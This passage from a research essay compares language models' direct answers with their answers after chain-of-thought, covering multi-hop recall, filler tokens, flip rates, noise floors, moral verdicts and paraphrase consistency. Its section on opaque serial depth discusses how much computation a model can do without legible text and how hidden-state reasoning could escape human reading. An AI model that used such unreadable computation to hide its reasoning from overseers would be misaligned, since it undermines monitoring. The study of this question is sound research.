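The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. One test used invented names, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. The models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Accuracy fell with more hops here too, and at six hops Kimi got 29% right while the other two were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both memory and the prompt, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%.

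Facts in the prompt are probably easier to combine than facts in the weights, because the model can consult the prompt at any layer but may only be able to access a fact in its weights at certain layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this. In two-hop questions, models identified the linking item (Spielberg, in the *Jaws* example) in early layers and used it in later ones. When the researchers copied the internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could use the layers in between again, up to 66% of previously wrong answers became right.

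A model can fail to work out an answer even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. In another of Detkov and colleagues' tests, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The main models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away requires searching several branches and excluding the direct neighbours, not just following a single chain.

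Training also limits what a model can work out without writing steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, named which of the first three was born in the same year. It then asked when one of the others was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Models of this size have plenty of layers for two steps, so this too is a failure of learning.

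If the results of *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) are typical, training a model to reason at length improves its reasoned answers but not its direct answers. The paper tested models that choose an option in a single pass, including Jev, a commercial System-1 model. Every model scored 21 to 38 points lower on questions that needed reasoning than on other questions, and the open models with 27 billion parameters got 62–70% of the reasoning questions right. Building such a model on a network that had been through reasoning training made almost no difference to accuracy on realistic tasks (87.2% against 87.4% at the smaller size, and 90.1% for both at the larger).

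### Filler tokens

In some experiments, the researcher inserts filler that contains no reasoning, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the model's answer. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their written reasoning. Recent large models often do gain from filler. Brauer and colleagues cite results by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

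Brauer and colleagues ran their own tests on three open models. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so they inserted an empty thinking block to suppress its reasoning trace. The table shows accuracy without and with filler, rounded to whole percentages.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number ("the age at which Mozart died plus 93") | 54% → 72% | – | – |
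| Sum of two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| A letter of a name the model must find (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| A short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler placed before the question didn't help. Kimi K2.5 could also produce the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

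The logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at a given layer into the token it most resembles, showed what happened during the filler dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

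The model's internal states at the dots affected its answers. The researchers tested this on questions that combine one fact with a number. They copied the internal states at the dots from one question into a run on another question with the same number but a different fact. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

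He and colleagues reconcile these gains with the theorems by arguing that filler adds width but not depth, so it can replace a trace only where a shallow computation was already enough. The chain of equations fits this description, because it is short enough for DeepSeek V3 to solve some examples in a single pass without filler. The logit lens shows the same intermediate values in the same order across layers with and without the dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the model writes it.

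Filler text doesn't reliably improve direct answers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the model multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero, partly because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. On a separate arithmetic task, accuracy was near zero with every kind of filler.

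The improvement is the most interesting result for research on belief, because dots add no new facts or considerations. When they turn a wrong answer into a right one, the model already had the information it needed. The term "direct answer" is also less well defined than it sounds, because any text between the question and the answer, such as a formatting instruction, may let the model do extra computation.

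### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead calculate a number for particular models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. They measure it as the depth, in elementary operations, of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. For example, adding four numbers has depth 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums then combined.

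Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, which shows how little a longer question deepens the computation. For the 1B model, the bound at maximum length is 4,490.

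These figures don't measure how much a model can reason without writing steps. Most of the operations are routine matrix arithmetic, and the true depth may be lower than the bound. Open models with far more parameters than these fail to combine four facts they know, so very little of the available depth provides usable steps of inference.

Opaque depth is more useful for comparing designs. An ordinary transformer with L layers and an internal width of D has an opaque depth of order L(log T + log D). Some proposed models would skip the written tokens and feed their internal states straight back into the network. If people can't read those states, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the hidden reasoning, reaching order L × T_cot × (log T + log D) for a trace of T_cot tokens. Such a model's output could look like a direct answer even after thousands of passes through the network.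 He et al. add that a small fixed number of hidden passes would not overcome the limits on direct answers, so the number would have to grow with the size of the problem.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, turns the idea into a measure that AI companies could report. Illegible reasoning is difficult to handle, since tokens that look like gibberish to people might still carry a model's intermediate results. Counting only legible text would solve this, but it would also reward companies for training models to write their reasoning in clean English, which could make that reasoning less faithful.

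### What a wrong direct answer shows

If a model answers the card question directly for a list of 40 shuffles and gets it wrong, that doesn't show that it disbelieves the right answer. Disbelief, like belief, requires a stable tendency, and the direct answer here is close to a random guess that may well change if the researcher describes the same shuffles in other words. The model might also accept every step if asked about them one at a time.

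Asking a yes-or-no question makes the problem harder to spot. Suppose that 60 arrangements are possible and the researcher asks, "Do the cards end up in the order D E B C A?" A model that cannot work out the order, and so treats all 60 as equally likely, will give "yes" a probability of 1/60. The normalised entropy of that answer is about 0.12, which by Wan and colleagues' measure is a strong belief that the answer is no. But the model would be just as confident in "no" for each of the other 59 arrangements, so its confidence reflects the number of possibilities, not any information about this one.

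If a list is long enough, the theorems also rule out the view that the trace only reports an answer the model had already reached. No single pass could have produced the right answer before the model began to write, so if the model reliably answers correctly after writing a trace, the trace must have helped compute the answer. In the card example, this computation is inference, because the starting order and the shuffles completely determine the final order.

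For shorter problems, a researcher can check whether this applies by testing the parts separately, as Detkov and colleagues did. If the model knows who directed *Jaws* and when Spielberg was born but gives the wrong year when asked when the director of *Jaws* was born, it has failed to combine two beliefs. If it gets one of the parts wrong, the mistake may reflect a false belief.

A model may also reach a correct direct answer by a shortcut. For example, it might answer "United States" to the Olympics question without working out which year was involved.

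All of this applies only to questions that need a series of steps. The theorems describe what happens as a problem grows. They don't establish whether a given model will fail on a given question, because for any single length, a big enough circuit could store all the answers in a table. Failure in practice also doesn't show that a single pass can't solve a problem. He and colleagues trained small networks on one task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, and at 128 items the networks got only a quarter of the answers right without writing steps.

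Many ordinary questions don't need long chains of steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), instruction-tuned models limited to 32 tokens scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. These weren't strictly direct answers, because the models could use up to 32 forward passes, but they had little room to write out reasoning.

So the depth limit does not explain a wrong direct answer about the capital of France. It also has no clear bearing on opinions. The dilemma about the teammate's credit has no list that could grow longer and no correct answer to compute, so the theorems do not rule out a model giving its settled view at once. If it says "keep quiet" directly and "tell the manager" after reasoning, the difference needs some other explanation. The exception is a dilemma that depends on working out consequences, such as who would lose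 the raise and how that would affect the team. Those may take two or three steps to work out, and the multi-hop results suggest that a direct answer can get them wrong.

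## How often the two answers disagree

When a question involves a long list of card shuffles, a direct answer is close to a guess, so it will usually differ from a correct answer after chain-of-thought. Most questions need far fewer steps, and whether the two answers differ on them depends on the question, how developers trained the model, and partly on chance.

### Separating real changes from noise

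A flip rate based on one direct answer and one reasoned answer per question can be well above zero even when reasoning changes nothing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, whether or not it reasons first. The two answers match if both are "yes" (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are "no" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they differ 32% of the time.

More generally, let p_i be the probability that the direct answer is option i, and q_i the probability that the reasoned answer is. The expected disagreement is

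D(p, q) = 1 − Σ_i p_i q_i

Two direct answers to the same question disagree with probability D(p, p) = 1 − Σ_i p_i², and two reasoned answers with probability D(q, q) = 1 − Σ_i q_i². The average of these two is the noise floor. Subtracting it gives the corrected flip rate:

D(p, q) − ½ [D(p, p) + D(q, q)] = ½ Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²

It is 0 when reasoning leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 1 when the model always gives one answer directly and always gives a different one after reasoning. These invented examples use a yes-or-no question:

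| Chance of "yes", direct | Chance of "yes", reasoned | Raw disagreement | Noise floor | Corrected | Does the more likely answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% | 32% | 0% | No |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 42% | 33% | 9% | No |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 68% | 32% | 36% | Yes |

Comparing majority votes can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. A vote over many samples would flip when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.55 to 0.45, but not when it falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The corrected rate squares the differences, so moderate shifts look small. It therefore makes sense to report it next to the raw rate.

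To estimate the corrected rate, a researcher needs at least two answers to each question in each mode. Suppose the direct answers are A, A, B and the reasoned answers are A, B, B. Of the nine pairs of one direct and one reasoned answer, five disagree (56%). Within each mode, two of the three pairs disagree (67%). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimate of −11 percentage points, so there is no sign of a real change, even though the majority answer flips from A to B. Negative estimates for single questions are sampling error and average out over many questions.

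The correction removes only disagreement due to chance. If a model answers badly without chain-of-thought because the format is unfamiliar, its answer probabilities with and without reasoning do differ, and the correction leaves all of that difference in place.

### Three kinds of model on reasoning tests

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the two answers in eight models, of which three were instruction-tuned, two were reasoning models and three were distilled. They used five sets of multiple-choice tests, mostly ones on which earlier work had found little or no benefit from chain-of-thought. CSQA tests common sense, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated steps, and MuSR consists of puzzles told as short stories, such as murder mysteries. The other two are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and sections of the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

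The distilled models gave a different answer after the trace in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The table shows accuracy before and after the trace for three models of the same size, one of each kind.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
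| CSQA | 87% → 86% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 47% → 78% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 58% → 56% | 61% → 75% | 22% → 89% |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

Instruction-tuned and reasoning models changed their answers about equally often, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the reasoning models' changes were more likely to correct a mistake. The gain in accuracy is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Changes from one wrong option to another don't affect it. Averaged over all the models and tests, the gain was about half a point for instruction-tuned models, 14 points for reasoning models and 30 points for distilled models. Given how often the models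 changed their answers, these gains imply that corrections made up at most about half of the changes for instruction-tuned models, at least about half for reasoning models, and between about half and three quarters for distilled models.

So when an instruction-tuned model changes its answer on these tests, it is about as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is hard to reconcile with the inference account, under which changes should tend towards what the model's premises imply. It fits random variation or construction better.

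Some of these flips are probably noise. Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran the reasoning and distilled models at a temperature of 0.6, so a second run of the same model can give a different answer. If the direct answer is always "yes" and the reasoned answer is "yes" 80% of the time, the two will differ in a fifth of single runs. The instruction-tuned models avoid this problem because they were run with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a second run would give the same answer. The paper does not report how often two reasoned answers from the same model disagree, so the share of flips due to noise is unknown.

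The 65% flip rate for distilled models has a different problem. On CSQA, which has five options, all three distilled models scored 19–20% before the trace, about what guessing would give. On StrategyQA they scored 47–48%, where guessing gives 50%. A random pick among five options differs from the answer after the trace 80% of the time, whatever the trace contains. Most of the distilled models' high flip rate on such tests therefore comes from a direct readout that did not work, and is weak evidence of how often reasoning changes a belief.

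Other direct readouts fail more plainly. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi K2.5 scored 79% when it reasoned about whether a text was positive or negative, and 3% when told to answer with just one of the two words. On maths the scores were 96% and 2%. Two stricter versions of the direct prompt did no better, and the paper concludes that the model cannot produce correct answers without reasoning. But guessing between the two words would be right about half the time, so 3% suggests that most of the model's replies were not answers at all. When Brauer and colleagues gave the same model an empty thinking block, it directly answered 31–39% of much harder questions correctly.

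### Moral verdicts

Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed correct answer that reasoning could lead a model towards. Madur wrote 100 scenarios himself. Fifteen were trolley problems (for example, whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), 25 were about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and 10 were about current controversies such as predictive policing. The other 50 were variants of 20 base cases, with different wording or different people involved. The models gave one of two verdicts on each scenario and chose the ethical framework behind it from six labels, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their consequences) or deontological (judging them by duties). The flip rates compare the majority of three direct answers with the majority of three answers after chain-of-thought.

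| Model | Verdict changed | 95% interval | Stated framework changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0–3% | 9% | 4–15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 0–3% | 10% | 4–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 2–11% | 11% | 5–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 3–14% | 19% | 12–27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 4–15% | 15% | 8–22% |

The intervals are wide, but those for the most stable models are probably too narrow. Madur computed them by repeatedly resampling the scenarios, which works poorly when only one verdict in 100 has changed. In that case, a standard exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 5%.

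Between 0 and 7 verdicts in 100 varied across Madur's repeated samples. That range somewhat overstates how many flips chance would produce, because majority votes smooth out some of the variation. For a two-way verdict, two majority votes of three disagree at most two thirds as often as three samples fail to agree. If samples disagree on 7 verdicts in 100, chance alone produces at most about 5 flips, and about 3 if the underlying split between the two verdicts is 80 to 20. The single flips for Claude and Gemini could therefore easily be noise, GPT-5.5's 6% is ambiguous, and the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen probably include some real changes.

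Even this floor may be too low for DeepSeek and Qwen, because they were run at temperature zero and their three traces for a scenario should be nearly identical. The repeated samples therefore can't show how many verdicts would have changed if the model had started its reasoning with a different consideration, which is what the construction account is about.

Noise is a bigger problem for the frameworks. Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict, since every model changed its framework more often than its verdict. But the framework label also varied across repeated samples in the same mode, on 4 to 22 of 100 scenarios. Labels can vary by chance more easily than verdicts because there are six labels and only two verdicts. Much of the 9–19% may come from models that would pick a different label if asked again in the same way.

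Madur also separated the 79 scenarios on which all five models gave the same verdict with thinking off from the 21 on which at least one disagreed. The disputed ones include pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing someone to find a ticking bomb, and autonomous weapons. His figures imply 25 verdict flips, with four in the agreed scenarios (about 1% of roughly 395 verdicts) and 21 in the disputed ones (about 20% of 105 verdicts).

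On the disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking. Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur treats this as suggestive because the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons he made. He also picked these scenarios because the models disagreed in one set of samples, so some of the disagreement was probably chance and would have shrunk in any second set, with or without thinking. For the same reason, the agreed scenarios could only lose agreement.

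Where the flips occur is still informative. Models rarely change their verdicts on the classic cases, which Madur notes probably appear in their training data along with the usual answers. They change their verdicts much more often on cases where philosophers also disagree, as the construction account predicts. But a model with an unsettled view would also give more varied answers to those cases without any reasoning, so only repeated traces could distinguish the two explanations.

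Reasoning can also leave the pattern of a model's judgments unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B decide which sources to trust, with thinking on and off. In both modes, all four models responded to whether a source's methods sounded scientific but hardly reacted to whether its numbers made sense, although thinking moved some of the scores up or down.

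### Where reasoning raises accuracy

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed published comparisons of answers with and without chain-of-thought and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought improved accuracy a lot in maths and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers after chain-of-thought unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

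More recent tests of small models show the same pattern task by task. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Some of their results follow, with direct accuracy first.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 9% → 85% | 20% → 90% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 16% → 45% | 13% → 74% |
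| Working out who is lying | 51% → 92% | 58% → 95% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 74% → 79% | 70% → 75% |
| Judging what caused an event | 53% → 59% | 56% → 55% |
| Recommending a film | 63% → 53% | 66% → 60% |
| Spotting the funny edit of a name | 71% → 62% | 54% → 51% |
| Mean of all 25 tasks | 46% → 69% | 52% → 77% |

With seven shuffled objects, a random guess is right 14% of the time, so both models were practically guessing when they answered directly. When reasoning changed an answer on this task, it mostly replaced a guess with a calculation. In film recommendation, the direct answers were better than the reasoned ones.

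Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to get better answers without a long trace. They copied the network's internal state at each token of a trace into its run on the direct prompt, and noted which of these states made it answer correctly. For each question, they combined the states that worked and those that failed into a single direction, and turned the model's state towards it before it began to answer. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than with full traces, and the outputs averaged only 19 tokens. The models can therefore reach many of these answers with much less text, but this doesn't show that they already believed them, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states had worked. When they instead used an average direction for a whole task, which can't carry the answer to any one question, accuracy stayed at about the level of direct answers.

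Reasoning can also help with simple factual questions, which need no calculation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, without thinking, could complete the original passage or answer a question placed right after it. They counted it as known if the model also answered four separate questions about it. Two of these asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

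The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. With thinking on, the share they could not recall fell to 11–12%. Thinking helped most with obscure facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from rarely visited pages and 11 points for facts from popular pages. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

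Calderon and colleagues found that these models gave the correct answer to the same question more consistently with thinking on. Thinking therefore did not just make answers more varied, so that one of the eight was more likely to be right, and such flips are not noise. They also don't fit the inference account very well, since recalling where a band first played doesn't seem to require inference. The reporting account fits somewhat better, provided that a model can hold a belief that a direct question fails to bring out.

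### Where reasoning lowers accuracy

Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy and still turn many right answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3 models with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. For the 32B model, thinking turned a wrong answer into a right one on 10.2% of questions and a right one into a wrong one on 6.3%. Accuracy rose by only about 4 points, although 16.5% of answers changed between right and wrong. On NQ_Open, a set of open factual questions, the same model's figures were 9.6% and 7.6%.

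Wang and colleagues found phrases such as "But wait" in many of the traces that overturned correct answers. They argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, longer thinking gives it no new evidence and more chances to confuse one person or place with another. This explanation is plausible for models that have stored fewer facts, and it helps reconcile their results with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found much larger gains in models that had stored nearly everything in the test.

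Some of these losses must be noise, and another part of the same paper suggests how many. To select training examples, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers per question in each mode from Qwen3-8B, over 76,523 TriviaQA questions. They kept a question only if thinking lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points or raised it by at least 70. Only 5,721 questions (7.5%) passed. In the simple comparison, the same model had changed between right and wrong on 19.2% of questions. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the selection ignored moderate changes, so they don't give an exact noise floor. Still, they suggest that reasoning did not reliably change the answer in many of the cases where the simple comparison showed a change.

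A gap between a reasoning model and another model can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two were also trained differently. Liu and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview did up to about 36% worse on these tasks than a model answering without a reasoning trace. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-4o.

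Newer comparisons avoid this problem by switching thinking on and off in the same model. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters in a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on. Gemma 4 31B did almost equally well in both modes on the tasks it had nearly mastered. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) similarly found that chain-of-thought helped little or not at all on questions about what a picture shows, and sometimes made answers worse.

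The commonsense results from *BrainBench* are weaker evidence than they look. Thinking raised the overall score of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%. Within categories, the changes ranged from a loss of 26.7 points to a gain of 33.3. But each category has only five questions, and the totals imply three responses per question, although the paper reports ten. With 15 responses per category, each response is worth 6.7 points, so the largest loss is a difference of four responses. On questions about the scope of a word, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points and Claude lost 20. The replies without thinking were also free-form, so they may have contained reasoning.

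Additional reasoning can lead a model to replace a correct answer it has already derived with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which R1-32B, a distilled model, solved an AIME maths problem with a smaller token budget but got it wrong with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned a correct answer. In one case, it found the right count of 220 with 4,000 tokens, but with 8,000 it decided that it might have overcounted and settled on 198. These runs compare shorter traces with longer ones, not direct answers with reasoned ones.

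### Why the rates differ

How often the two answers disagree depends mostly on the type of question, because that affects how accurate the direct answer already is. When most direct answers are correct, as in reading comprehension, there are more right answers that reasoning could make wrong than wrong answers it could correct.

A high flip rate can also reflect how the model was trained. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models may rely on traces because they learned from the worked reasoning of a stronger model and, unlike the other models, had no further training on human preferences. The effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning is less clear. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to think corrected themselves in 21–55% of their responses, against 3–15% for comparison models. But the reasoning models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested changed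 their first answer no more often than the instruction-tuned ones. Many of the corrections reasoning models write may concern intermediate steps, or lead back to the answer the model would have given directly.

Whether a trace changes the answer also depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a trace makes "no" three times as likely relative to "yes". If "yes" started at 0.6, it falls to 0.33 and the more likely answer changes. If it started at 0.9, it falls only to 0.75 and the answer stays the same. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the normalised entropy of the answer options before any reasoning. On CSQA, it averaged 0.14 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for reasoning models, but 0.59 for distilled models. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models had higher entropy on GPQA, at 0.44 and 0.55, and also gained more from a trace there than on CSQA.

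Low confidence doesn't always lead to large gains, however. The reasoning models' entropy was highest on StrategyQA, at 0.72, but they gained only 7 or 8 points there. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.72 means a split of about 80 to 20, as in the first example above. Two answers sampled from that split would disagree 32% of the time, even without any reasoning.

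## Which answer stays the same when the question is reworded

A flip rate compares a direct answer with a reasoned answer to one wording of a question, so it can't show which one changes less when the question is reworded. Testing that requires asking the question in several wordings, then comparing the direct answers with each other and the reasoned answers with each other. If the reasoned answers vary less, that is a reason to treat them as the model's belief. This evidence is limited, because a model that gets more questions right will also give matching answers more often.

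### Measuring consistency

Suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question in five wordings, and the model answers yes, yes, yes, yes and no. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two wordings picked at random get the same answer. Six of the ten pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 60%. Another measure is the share of paraphrase sets that contain conflicting answers. This set counts as a conflict, just as one that splits three to two would. Accuracy on all versions is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. If the right answer here is yes, the model was right on 80% of the wordings, but the question doesn't count toward that share.

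*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions. Of the questions the paper took from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording, and 25.0% in every wording. The paper also reports a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all wordings. Average accuracy can stay the same despite these mismatches. On one set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23% but scored 16.9% both on its answers to the original wordings and on its most common answers, because it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

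Higher accuracy improves all these measures even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability c, and its errors on different wordings are independent. Two wordings get the same answer if both answers are right or both are wrong:

agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

| Accuracy | Two wordings agree | Nine wordings all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.4% |
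| 0.80 | 68% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 63% |

Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore increases agreement from 68% to 90.5%, even though the model is no better at ignoring the wording. The last column shows that the share of sets with conflicting answers depends heavily on how many wordings the researcher tries. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that is right only 5% of the time would also give matching answers 90.5% of the time.

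A model gets some questions right in every wording and others wrong in every wording, so its errors are not independent. Actual disagreement is therefore lower than the predicted 2c(1 − c). If reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording, actual disagreement should fall by a larger proportion than predicted disagreement.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

In Faghih's study, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, following cues such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone". The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the question set. The models ran with deterministic decoding, so the same wording always got the same answer.

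The researchers ran six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. The table shows the mismatch rate in each case, with thinking off first. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and MATH-500 contains harder maths problems.

| Qwen3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
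| 1.7B | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4B | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
| 32B | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Thinking lowered the mismatch rate at every size on three of the four sets, but on SimpleQA it raised the rate at four of the six sizes.

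Even with thinking off, the models almost certainly wrote out some working for the maths problems, so those answers were not direct. The paper reports no instruction to answer without working. Qwen2.5-7B, which has no thinking mode, solved 91.0% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as in Mehrafarin and Konstas's test with chain-of-thought and far more than in their test without it. *Thinking Inertia* likewise found steps of inference in nearly all responses to open-ended maths problems with thinking off. The two maths columns therefore probably compare short written working with long written working. The factual columns come closer to comparing direct and reasoned answers, because a short factual question needs less working, although a model could still write a few sentences before answering.

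For the factual questions, from SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues compared grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) instead of the answers themselves. If the right answer is Paris and a model answers Lyon to one wording and Marseille to another, it counts as consistent. The Qwen3 models got at most 5% of SimpleQA questions right, so nearly all the changes in grade were between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen2.5-7B was the most consistent of all 13 models, with a mismatch rate of 1.8%, but it declined to answer 97% of the questions. Qwen3-0.6B declined 90% of them with thinking off and 38% with thinking on, which explains much of the jump in its mismatch rate. Consistently declining to answer may be a good sign that a model has no belief on the subject, but it doesn't show that the answers the model does give are consistent.

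The mismatch rate also depends a lot on the single answer to the original wording, whereas pairwise disagreement weighs all the wordings equally. On SimpleQA, thinking made almost no difference to consistency for the four models from 4B to 32B, changing pairwise disagreement by at most 0.02 in either direction.

### Steadier, or only more accurate?

On GSM8K, we can check how much of the gain in consistency comes from accuracy. The paper reports the average accuracy across wordings, c, and how often one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong. The last column below is the rate of such disagreement predicted by the formula 2c(1 − c).

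| Qwen3 size | Accuracy, off → on | Actual disagreement, off → on | Predicted disagreement, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 58.3% → 78.4% | 0.23 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.34 |
| 1.7B | 77.4% → 85.4% | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.25 |
| 4B | 85.6% → 90.9% | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| 8B | 87.0% → 91.0% | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.16 |
| 14B | 89.0% → 91.1% | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| 32B | 88.9% → 90.5% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

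Actual disagreement was 43% to 49% of predicted disagreement at every size, with thinking on or off. Thinking made these answers steadier by about as much as the rise in accuracy alone would predict.

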